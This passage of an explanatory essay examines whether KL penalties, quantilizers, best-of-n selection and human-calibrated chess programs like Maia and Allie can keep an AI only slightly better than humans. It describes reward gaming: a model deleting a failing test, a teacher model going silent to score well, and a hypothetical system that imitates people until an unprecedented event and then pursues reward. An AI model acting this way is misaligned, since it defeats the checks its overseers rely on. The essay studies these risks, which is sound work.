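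In the earlier bug example, 1 programmer in 100 deletes the failing test. An honest repair passes nine of the ten tests and scores 0.9, while a deletion scores 1. The formula multiplies the odds of a deletion by exp(0.1/β).

| β | Chance of deleting the test | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.02 turns a rare cheat into the usual response. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the score, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A developer who wants to keep the distance fixed is therefore better off setting a KL budget directly.

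The formula doesn't change the relative odds of two outputs with the same reward. If the reference model produces one correct proof 100 times as often as another, so does the fine-tuned model, however small β is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with weak penalties and equal rewards for correct answers, the best policy tends to concentrate on a single kind of high-scoring output. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the fine-tuned model's outputs stay as varied as the reference model's.

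### How KL penalties and quantilizers are related

Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, also showed that they belong to the same family as KL penalties. Writing as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor replaced the KL divergence in the objective with a more general measure named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln( average under P of (P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1) )

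The *order* α determines how much the measure depends on the outputs whose probability has grown most.

| Order α | What the penalty measures | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | How much reference behaviour the policy has dropped entirely | Close to a maximizer |
| 1 | The average of ln(P/Q), which is the KL divergence | The reference reweighted by exp(r/β) |
| Infinity | The logarithm of the largest ratio P/Q | A quantilizer |

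The first row comes from a reader's comment on Taylor's note. At order 0, a policy incurs no penalty for putting nearly all its probability on the best output, as long as it leaves a little on every other output.

A KL budget limits only the average log-ratio between a policy's probabilities and the reference's, so it can let a rare action become much more likely. If people cause a disaster 1 time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause it at most 10 times in a million. That quantilizer is 2.30 nats from its reference. Another policy at the same distance could cause the disaster 1 time in 5 if it otherwise behaved like the reference. A KL budget therefore doesn't limit expected harm the way a quantilizer does.

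Taylor illustrates one difficulty with a Sudoku puzzle that a person and an AI can both solve, but by different methods. An AI that imitates how the person fills in the grid will rarely solve it. A quantilizer based on that imitation will also usually fail, unless q is tiny. An AI fine-tuned with a KL penalty may solve the puzzle, but by making some moves far more likely than they were in the imitation, so there is little assurance that it works as a person would.

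### Converting a KL budget into Elo points

For simple ways of choosing among outputs, we can calculate how large a lead a system gains at each distance from its reference policy. In best-of-n, for example, the system draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the best. A judge compares that answer with one more draw from the reference policy. All n + 1 answers come from the same source, so each is equally likely to be the best. The system loses only if the extra draw is best, so it wins n/(n + 1) of comparisons, which is odds of n to 1. Elo ratings add 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds, so the system's lead is 400 × log₁₀(n) points.

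To find the distance, describe each answer by u, the share of reference answers that it beats. Under the reference policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n its density is n × u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

A quantilizer samples only from the best fraction q of the reference model's answers, making each 1/q times as likely, so its KL divergence from the reference model is ln(1/q). When the two are compared, the reference model's answer falls outside that fraction with probability 1 − q and loses. Otherwise each is equally likely to win, so the quantilizer wins 1 − q/2 of comparisons.

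| Rule | Wins against one reference draw | Elo lead | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 66.7% | 120 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-10 | 90.9% | 400 | 1.40 |
| Best-of-100 | 99.0% | 800 | 3.62 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95.0% | about 510 | 2.30 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 99.5% | about 920 | 4.61 |

For all but the smallest budgets, each extra nat adds about 174 Elo points under either best-of-n or a quantilizer. Best-of-n gives a slightly larger lead for the same budget. At 2.30 nats, for example, a system using best-of-26 would lead by about 570 points, compared with 510 for one using a quantilizer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports the same advantage for best-of-n over a rule that redraws until an answer passes a threshold, which is effectively a quantilizer.

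The table assumes that no two answers tie. Beirami and colleagues proved that its formulas for best-of-n's distance and win rate, n/(n + 1), are only upper limits, though researchers had often treated the distance formula as exact. Their simplest example is a question with one right and one wrong answer, which the reference gives equally often. However large n is, best-of-n can't win more than 75% of comparisons, because half of the reference's answers are already right. Its lead is at most 191 points and its distance at most 0.69 nats, whereas the table's formulas would put best-of-1,000 ahead by 1,200 points at 5.91 nats.

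The table also covers only one decision. If a chess program chose the best of ten human moves at each of 40 turns, its total distance could reach 56 nats. The calculation doesn't show how many more games the program would win, but a small advantage on every move might be enough to win nearly all of them.

The lead is over the reference policy, so it is a margin over humans only if the reference performs at human level. If the reference is a model rated 300 points above people, best-of-10 puts the system about 700 points above them, assuming the odds multiply. The system also has to select on the same quality the judge cares about, because if it selects on a proxy reward, the table gives its lead in proxy reward.

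### How much better the answers can get

An Elo lead shows how often one answer beats another, but not by how much. For that there is a separate limit, which applies when scores under the reference policy follow a bell curve or have no more extreme values than a bell curve would. If σ is the standard deviation of those scores and K is the KL budget, the average can rise by at most

σ × √(2K)

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof. A standard inequality from information theory implies that, for any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the formula σ√(2K).

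Best-of-10 comes close to this limit. If scores follow a bell curve, it raises the average by 1.54 standard deviations, and the most any policy could gain with the same KL divergence (1.40 nats) is 1.67. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 gains 1.75, out of a possible 2.15 at its KL divergence of 2.30 nats.

Suppose human answers to an exam question have a standard deviation of 10 marks. A system that starts from human answers and has a KL budget of 2 nats can average at most 20 marks more than people. A budget of 8 nats raises that limit to 40 marks, and a budget of 0.125 nats lowers it to 5.

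For scores between zero and a fixed maximum, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar limit, the maximum times √(K/2). A developer who wants to raise a success rate by no more than 10 percentage points can therefore set K to 0.02 nats. The KL divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time is also about 0.02 nats, so the limit is nearly exact when the success rate starts at 50%.

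This is the best support so far for the third premise, that some rule can set the margin to a small value. The limit applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the score, as long as true quality has a suitable spread under the reference, and it holds whatever the system was trained to raise. The developer needs to measure only the system's distance from the reference and the spread of the reference's results, not the system's performance. However, the budget has to apply to the task in question, because an average over many tasks can hide a large change in one domain. The formula also limits only improvement, so a system can stay within the budget and still become worse than the reference.

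### When a higher score means worse answers

Systems get worse when they optimize an imperfect score too far. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimized language models against the smaller models' scores, which served as proxies for the gold score.

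The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-n improves answers most at d = 2, or 4 nats. At 16 nats the answers are no better than the reference's, and beyond that they are worse. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using results up to best-of-1,000, then used it to correctly predict results up to best-of-60,000, about 10 nats from the reference.

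Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimize. A policy can reach a large KL through changes unrelated to the score, or change its behaviour substantially with a small but well-targeted change in KL. The Elo figures above are therefore close to the largest gain possible for a given KL, and a system trained by reinforcement learning may gain much less. A developer can use KL to limit the margin but can't infer the size of the margin from it.

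The KL penalty did little good in these experiments. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The problem also occurs in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found nearly the same curves for methods that train directly on people's preferences.

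Aminian and colleagues studied a version of best-of-n that picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the top one. This reduced over-optimization, especially when the scores came from a low-quality proxy.

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues added the amount of training data to the picture. People's preferences reach a reward model as comparisons between pairs of answers. If there are M comparisons, and a fraction p of the answers in them are relevant to a given request, then the true gain is at most

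σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Once K passes the second quantity, a larger budget can't raise this ceiling, and the system risks learning the proxy's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. That peak grew in proportion to the square root of ln M, and the fitted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation, or about 95% when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M without the square root fitted about equally well.

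The peak grows very slowly with data. If it were exactly proportional to the square root of ln M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Collecting less data to hold the margin down would give the system a worse score to optimize and make over-optimization start sooner.

### Scores with extreme values

The limit of σ × √(2K) fails if the reference policy's scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare only slowly. Wealth is heavy-tailed, for example, but human height isn't. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that with a heavy-tailed score, however high an average we choose, some policy reaches it while staying arbitrarily close to the reference.

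The policy copies the reference nearly all the time but gives an extreme output slightly more often. Suppose 1 in a million of the reference's outputs scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such outputs 1 time in 100 gains about 10 points or more on average, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Now suppose 1 output in a trillion scores above a million. Giving those 1 time in 100,000 also adds about 10 points or more, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. Outputs even further out in the tail can give the same gain with a still smaller KL divergence.

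Whether this matters depends on where the extreme scores come from. Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into true value and error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, the proxy reward can become enormous while the true value stays at the reference model's level. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If neither is heavy-tailed and the two are independent, loosening the penalty improves the true value, and the improvement is unlimited if the true value has no upper bound.

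Quantilizing has the same problem. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a natural way to build a quantilizer, by sampling from a model on condition that the output is good enough. Kwa and colleagues studied this kind of selection, keeping only outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, the true value again falls back to the reference's level as the threshold rises.

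Catastrophic Goodhart is more wasteful than dangerous for a developer who wants a small margin, because the system is no better than its reference despite its high score. The same mathematics is more worrying when applied to harm, because a policy very close to human behaviour can still have a very high expected harm if a few rare actions do enormous damage.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed mostly safe in this respect. The researchers used two open models to score 30,000 random strings of text, and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a chatbot as well. The smaller model's scores roughly followed a bell curve, as did the larger model's scores for the chatbot's text. The larger model's scores for random text had more extreme values than a bell curve, and the researchers could not tell from their tests whether these scores were heavy-tailed. They also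 searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by a few hundredths of a point. But error and true value are probably not independent in practice, and future sources of reward may have heavier tails. For example, a few extreme outcomes could dominate a score based on profit.

### When the reference only imitates people

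So far we have assumed that the reference policy is given. In practice, if a developer wants a system to stay close to human behaviour, the reference has to be a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that closeness to such a model may be very weak evidence of closeness to the people themselves.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence isn't an ordinary distance, because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality. This is the rule that if two towns are each within a mile of a station, they are within two miles of each other. Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model of them takes it 1% of the time. The divergence from the people to the model is only 0.01 nats. A system that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes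 does something they never do.

Training a model to imitate people reduces the KL divergence from people to the model, and a KL penalty during fine-tuning reduces the divergence from the fine-tuned system to that model. Neither guarantees a small divergence from the fine-tuned system to people.

#### Behaviour in new situations

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an idealized imitator that learns by Bayes' rule. It considers every computable account of how people behave, gives simpler accounts more weight at the start, and drops accounts that fail to predict what people do. The argument has four steps:

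1. Take any account of human behaviour that fits the data, and choose an event that has never happened, such as a particular message appearing on a screen.
2. Write a second account that agrees with the first until the event happens. After that, it predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward.
3. Both accounts fit the data equally well, because the event has never happened. The second is longer only by the few instructions that describe the event and the search for reward.
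4. Each extra bit of length halves an account's weight. If the instructions take 30 bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 1 in 2³⁰ once the event happens.

A system can therefore behave like the imitator until the event, then pursue reward for the rest of its existence, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of 30 bits, or about 21 nats. This total doesn't depend on how many actions follow the event or on how safely the people behaved.

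More training data helps very little. As the data grows, some events stop being unprecedented, and those that remain unprecedented take more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits needed to describe the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

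A tighter budget reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. With 0.19 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-2, a system could still make the 30-bit switch about 1 time in 80. If it had to spread those 0.19 nats evenly over 1,000 lifetime decisions, it could raise its success rate on each by at most about one percentage point. So a budget that allows a useful margin on a single decision is very restrictive over a lifetime of work, but still doesn't rule out the switch.

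The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, because considering every computable account would take infinite computation. It also shows only that a bad policy exists within the KL budget, and training may not find it.

#### A teacher that stops talking

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an AI to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and was also the reference policy. A second model rated how positive the student's replies sounded, and the teacher's reward depended on that rating. The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but it either failed to restrain the teacher once the teacher found a high-reward strategy or was so strong that the teacher learned nothing. They then built a system that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation,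 and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the budget. After that, the original Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. Another AI model judged the original Mixtral to be the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% of those with the 10-nat version.

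A KL budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour almost certain only if the reference model already produces it at least about 1 time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. The trained teacher therefore probably differed more from people than from the model that imitated them.

The average KL per word was also misleading. In longer conversations, the same total KL budget meant less KL per word, but the teacher was silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total KL.

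The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple and scores well, but the teacher did not wait for an unprecedented event before going silent, and the system was too weak to search for the best possible policy. The KL budgets were also large for keeping a margin small. Ten nats is about the KL divergence of best-of-60,000 sampling, which would give a lead of about 1,900 Elo points on a single decision.

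#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, a *pessimistic* imitator. It uses a set of credible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model predicts that a person will brake 70% of the time and steer 30% of the time, while another predicts 50% for each. The imitator brakes with probability 50% and steers with probability 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases, a person decides what to do.

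If the true account is in the set, the imitator never overstates how likely people are to do something. A system's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. If people would never take an action, the system can't take it either. Requests for help also become rare over time.

Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator at a practical cost. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of accounts, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility. They accept that staying close to people limits performance, and describe the goal as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". This is close to deliberately keeping the margin small, but they don't offer a way to set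 its size.

### Dropped penalties and moving references

Training practice has partly moved away from KL limits since 2025, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty because, its developers argue, a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. DAPO also rewards only correct final answers to mathematics problems, which leaves less room for gaming than a learned reward model. The developers' 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a basic version of the earlier method. They did not test how much of the gain came from dropping the penalty.

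Other developers have adopted this method. *UloRL* (2025) also removes the KL penalty when training models on very long answers, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO's objective to train models that write, test and repair programs.

DAPO still restricts how much the policy changes in a single update. Once an output has become 1.28 times as likely as it was before the update, the model gets no further reward for raising its probability. But each update is compared only with the policy just before it, so increases can compound, and DAPO doesn't limit the total change. Eighteen increases of that size could raise an output's probability from 1% to 85%.

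Most papers still include a KL penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey of training methods. They may do so for reasons unrelated to the margin. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that a KL penalty can keep training stable when the model learns from answers that an older version of it produced. The use of a penalty is therefore not evidence that the developer is trying to keep the model close to its reference.

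A third approach keeps the penalty but updates the reference during training. The survey reports that training with a fixed reference tends to stall after a few hundred steps, because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective. ProRL solves this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) applies the method to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The penalty was very light (β = 0.0001), and the developers reset the reference when results got worse or stopped improving. By the end of training, scores had risen by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

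Resetting the reference to the current model returns the measured divergence to zero, although the model is as far from the original as before. Best-of-n shows how quickly that distance can grow. If a developer trains a model to reproduce the best of ten answers from its reference, makes that model the new reference and repeats the process, the second model is trained to reproduce the best of a hundred answers from the original.

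| Rounds | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original (nats) | Elo lead over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 400 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 3.62 | 800 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 8.21 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 1.40 | 17.42 | 3,200 |

The total after two rounds is 3.62 nats, which is more than twice 1.40, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. A developer who looked only at the current penalty would see the same small figure in every round.

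A developer could detect the growth by measuring the model's total divergence from the original model, and could stop it by capping that total. Training would then stall, as it does with a fixed reference. NVIDIA's developers treated the stall as a fault to fix, but a developer who wanted to keep the margin small would have to accept it.

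## Game programs built to play at a chosen strength

Free chess programs have been better than every human for years, so a programmer who wants to give people an even game has to weaken the program. Several programmers have tried to make a program play at a chosen Elo rating, and thousands of people have played against one of these programs. Games are therefore the best available test of whether a developer can set an AI's margin over humans.

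### Making a strong program err on purpose

Stockfish has a setting that limits its strength to a chosen rating between 1320 and 3190, according to its *UCI & Commands*. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the limited program picks at least four candidate moves and adds a random bonus to the scores of the weaker ones. At lower ratings, the bonuses are larger and the program looks fewer moves ahead.

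Stockfish's strength setting is accurate when programs play each other. Joost VandeVondele, who added it in 2019, ran a tournament among 17 limited versions of Stockfish and two other programs. Every limited version's measured rating came within 45 points of the chosen one, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019). But no human took part, and VandeVondele called the link to outside ratings a bit weak. The two other programs finished about 200 points apart in the tournament but were 300 apart on a public rating list.

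Stockfish's developers later recalibrated the setting, again using a rating list for programs. In *elo ratings in stockfish*, Kaufman points out that such lists show larger rating differences than human ratings would, so weak players should do worse than strong ones against a version set to their own rating. Suppose the list makes every gap 50% larger and agrees with human ratings at 2000. A version set to 1500 would then play like a person rated 1667, and someone rated 1500 would score 28% against it instead of 50%. Kaufman asked other players whether this happens in practice.

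Stockfish at limited strength also makes different mistakes from a person with the same rating. In a survey for *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), a player rated 1139 complained of bizarre and even catastrophic moves. The player wrote that a novice might overlook an obvious attack but would never give up the queen for no reason.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested Stockfish weakened in another common way, by limiting how far ahead it looked. The 15 versions chose the same move as people rated 1100 to 1900 between 33% and 41% of the time. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones, and the strongest versions matched even weak players' moves most often. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish looks makes it lose more often without making its moves more like a weak player's.

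This matters for oversight because a program that mixes excellent moves with blunders can have the same rating as a steady amateur. Its margin over the amateur is zero on average, but many of its moves may be too deep for the amateur to judge. The full-strength program also remains intact, and anyone can turn the limit off.

### Learning to play at each level

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's own program, Maia, learns from people instead. It consists of nine models, each trained on 12 million online games between players in one 100-point band, from 1100 to 1900. Given a position, a model predicts the move that such a player would make, without looking ahead. At their best the models matched between 51% and 53% of human moves, and each did best on players close to the level it had learned from. (*Maia-2* (2024) replaces the nine models with a single one that covers all levels.)

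A model trained to predict a player's moves may not match the player's strength. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest Maia models seem to beat the players they imitate, while the strongest falls hundreds of Elo points short. Strong players plan ahead, which a model that only predicts the next move does poorly.

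Zhang and colleagues designed their program, Allie, to fix this. They trained a model with 355 million parameters on 91 million games of blitz, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. For each position, the model predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win.

The model also receives both players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues represent a rating as a blend of two learned signals, one for a 500-rated beginner and one for a 3000-rated professional. A rating of 1500, for example, is 60% beginner and 40% professional. Because the blend varies smoothly, the model can learn about ratings for which it has few games.

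Allie takes on its opponent's rating and explores possible continuations before moving. It explores 50 on average, and the number for each position is proportional to the time it predicts a person would spend there, so it searches difficult positions more than obvious ones, as people do.

Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of Allie, along with Maia, in 7,483 games against 2,412 people rated from 1000 to 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They sorted the games into 200-point bands by the human's rating. In each band, they compared the average human rating with the rating at which the program performed.

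| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie imitating a 2500-rated player, always choosing the likeliest move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Maia, using the model nearest the opponent's rating | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with equal search on every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
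| Allie with search matched to human thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

The stronger side would score about 57% at the average gap of 49 Elo points and 63% at the largest gap of 95 points. Some of the average gap may be noise. If the five programs shared the games equally and each played evenly across the bands, a band had about 190 games, enough to estimate a rating only to within about 50 points either way.

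When told to play like a 2500-rated player, Allie performed 364 points below that level without search. Matching the amount of search to human thinking time added about 390 points against the strongest players, but only about 60 against the weakest, against whom Allie was already slightly too strong without search.

This is good evidence that a developer can set a program's strength to within about 100 points of a chosen human level. To get a small margin over one player, a developer could presumably give Allie a rating slightly above that player's. But the test covered only fast games and only levels that many people have reached. A program meant to be slightly better than the world champion would have no human games at its target level to learn from and no opponents at that level to be tested against.

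### Searching for better moves while staying close to people

Jacob and colleagues studied a method that could in principle exceed the human range of strength while staying fairly close to human habits. Their programs search for strong moves but are penalized for departing from a model of human play, much like the KL penalty in fine-tuning. They first applied this to chess and Go, using Maia as the human model for chess and a model trained on about 73,000 professional games for Go. The table shows how often the program's preferred move matched the move a person made.

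| Weight on human play | Chess, players rated 1100 | Chess, players rated 1900 | Go, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 51.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

A little search makes the program both stronger and better at predicting people's moves, but too much makes it play less like a person. The best weight on imitating human moves is lower for stronger players, which fits the idea that they plan more. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia's predictions worse, but Jacob and colleagues used different settings.

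At some weights, the program won more than 90% of its games against the human model alone, a lead of at least 380 Elo points, and still predicted human moves better than that model did. But this measure of human likeness isn't sensitive to strength. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the Maia models for ratings of 1100 and 1900 choose the same move 65% of the time, although a player with an 800-point lead would expect to score 99%. So even if most of a system's choices look human, a developer can't conclude that its margin is small.

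Jacob and colleagues then developed a version called piKL for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and reveal them together. They used the variant in which players can't send messages. Success depends on cooperation as well as competition, so a program has to anticipate what people will do. Increasing λ, the strength of piKL's KL penalty, keeps the program closer to a model of human play.

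Seven equal players would each average a score of 14.3%. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as the human model did, and it scored 1.4 times that average against six copies of the model. With λ at 0.001, which penalizes departures from human play only lightly, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and was about 6% better at predicting people.

Jacob and colleagues also proved that, after enough rounds of search, the program's KL divergence from the human model can't exceed the largest possible reward divided by λ. If the largest reward is 1, the limit is 10 nats when λ is 0.1 and 1,000 nats when λ is 0.001. Both limits are far too loose to guarantee a small margin, so the evidence that piKL stays human-like comes from testing it.

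Changing λ can produce players of different strengths. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a range of values to model people with different levels of skill. But the penalty doesn't by itself keep a program at human level. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes two programs trained with a successor to piKL. They played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo.

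### Imitators that beat their teachers

Training a program only to imitate people, with no search or reward, may not keep it at or below their level. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models only to predict the next move in online games, limiting the data to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The first two models reached a rating of around 1500, about 500 and 200 points above the best players in their data. The third did not exceed the best players in its data.

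The improvement depended on the *sampling temperature*, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. At temperature 1, the model chooses each move as often as it predicts people would, and near 0 it almost always chooses the most likely move. The first two models outplayed their teachers at a temperature of 0.001.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among six mistakes. Applying a temperature of T usually means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

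| Temperature | Chance of the best move | KL divergence from the players (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 51% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.92 |

The model's top choice is in effect the move that the most players would choose. Players make different mistakes, so no single mistake is as common as the best move. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that copies the players' mixture of moves exactly can't beat the best of them, if all of them contribute equally to every position. Consistent with this, Allie performed only 34 points above its 1100-rated opponents when it played without search at temperature 1.

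Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the 1000-level model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by over 5 points in some positions. A typical weak player would probably have blundered in those positions.

Voting fails when people make the same mistake. If 40% of players fall into one trap and only 30% find the best move, a model at low temperature falls into the trap every time because it picks the most common move. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500-level model failed to improve because the players it learned from made less varied moves. Random errors may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000.

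The models' ratings are indirect because they come from games against Stockfish, which Zhang and colleagues had rated in games against Maia. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the models remove errors and don't find solutions beyond a human expert. Still, a developer who uses an imitation model as a human-level reference policy should measure its performance at the temperature it will run at.

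Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives five ways in which an imitator can do better than its teachers:

- **Noise.** The imitator averages out people's random errors, as in the chess experiment.
- **Specialization.** People mostly write about what they know, so a model can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist.
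- **Interpolation.** The model combines facts that no single person knows.
- **Priors.** The model makes different assumptions about what patterns to expect, and may find a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed.
- **Tacit knowledge.** People can often recognize good work that they can't produce, and a model that learns their judgments can search for work that satisfies them.

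Interpolation can work even when there are no errors to remove. Suppose a cake with butter and eggs scores 15 out of 20. One baker knows that leaving out the butter lowers the score to 11, and another knows that leaving out the eggs lowers it to 9. If the effects add up, a model that learns from both bakers can predict a score of 5 for a cake with neither ingredient, which neither baker could do alone.

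An imitator can also do worse than its teachers. In Cunningham's model, this happens when people write down only some of what they observed, or when they write about subjects they don't understand. In a task with many steps, small errors can also lead the imitator into situations its teachers never faced, where it has nothing to copy.

Whether an imitator counts as superhuman depends on the baseline. Cunningham's weakest standard is to make smaller errors than people do on average, and the strictest is to beat whichever person is best on each question. An imitator can beat the best individual overall by removing noise and combining specialists, but meeting the strictest standard takes one of the other three mechanisms. In 2023 Cunningham found little clear evidence of such performance, partly because many benchmarks use human answers as the answer key and so can't show an AI surpassing them.

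### What made control possible

Chess programmers had four advantages in setting a program's strength:

1. **One task.** The rules are the same in every game, so a rating from last month's games still applies to today's.
2. **One agreed score.** Both players accept what counts as a win, a draw or a loss.
3. **Many human opponents.** People at every level play more than a million games a day on Lichess, which records each move and the time it took.
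4. **Constant feedback.** A blitz game takes minutes, so testers can discover within weeks that a program is too strong.

Zhang and colleagues found that a shortage of human games limited Allie's ability to predict moves, and slow games are much scarcer than fast ones. Accurate control of playing strength also came years after programs had surpassed humans. According to AI Impacts, a chess program passed the best human rating in 2006, while Maia appeared in 2020 and Allie in 2024. A developer who wants to stop just above human level needs this control before the system reaches that level.

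Persuasion has some of these advantages. A tester can ask thousands of people for their opinions before and after a conversation and get results within a day. But persuasion covers very different tasks, such as changing someone's view on a tax and talking an employee into revealing a password. It also has no agreed score, because an opinion that shifts today may shift back next month. Training a model to imitate people is an especially doubtful way to limit its persuasiveness, because if people recognize persuasive writing better than they can produce it, a model that learns from their reactions may become more persuasive than any of them.

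Research lacks all four to some degree. Projects differ, experts disagree about which results matter, and an idea's value may take years to become clear. There are many researchers, but they publish finished papers and rarely record each choice and mistake, the kind of data Maia and Allie learned from.

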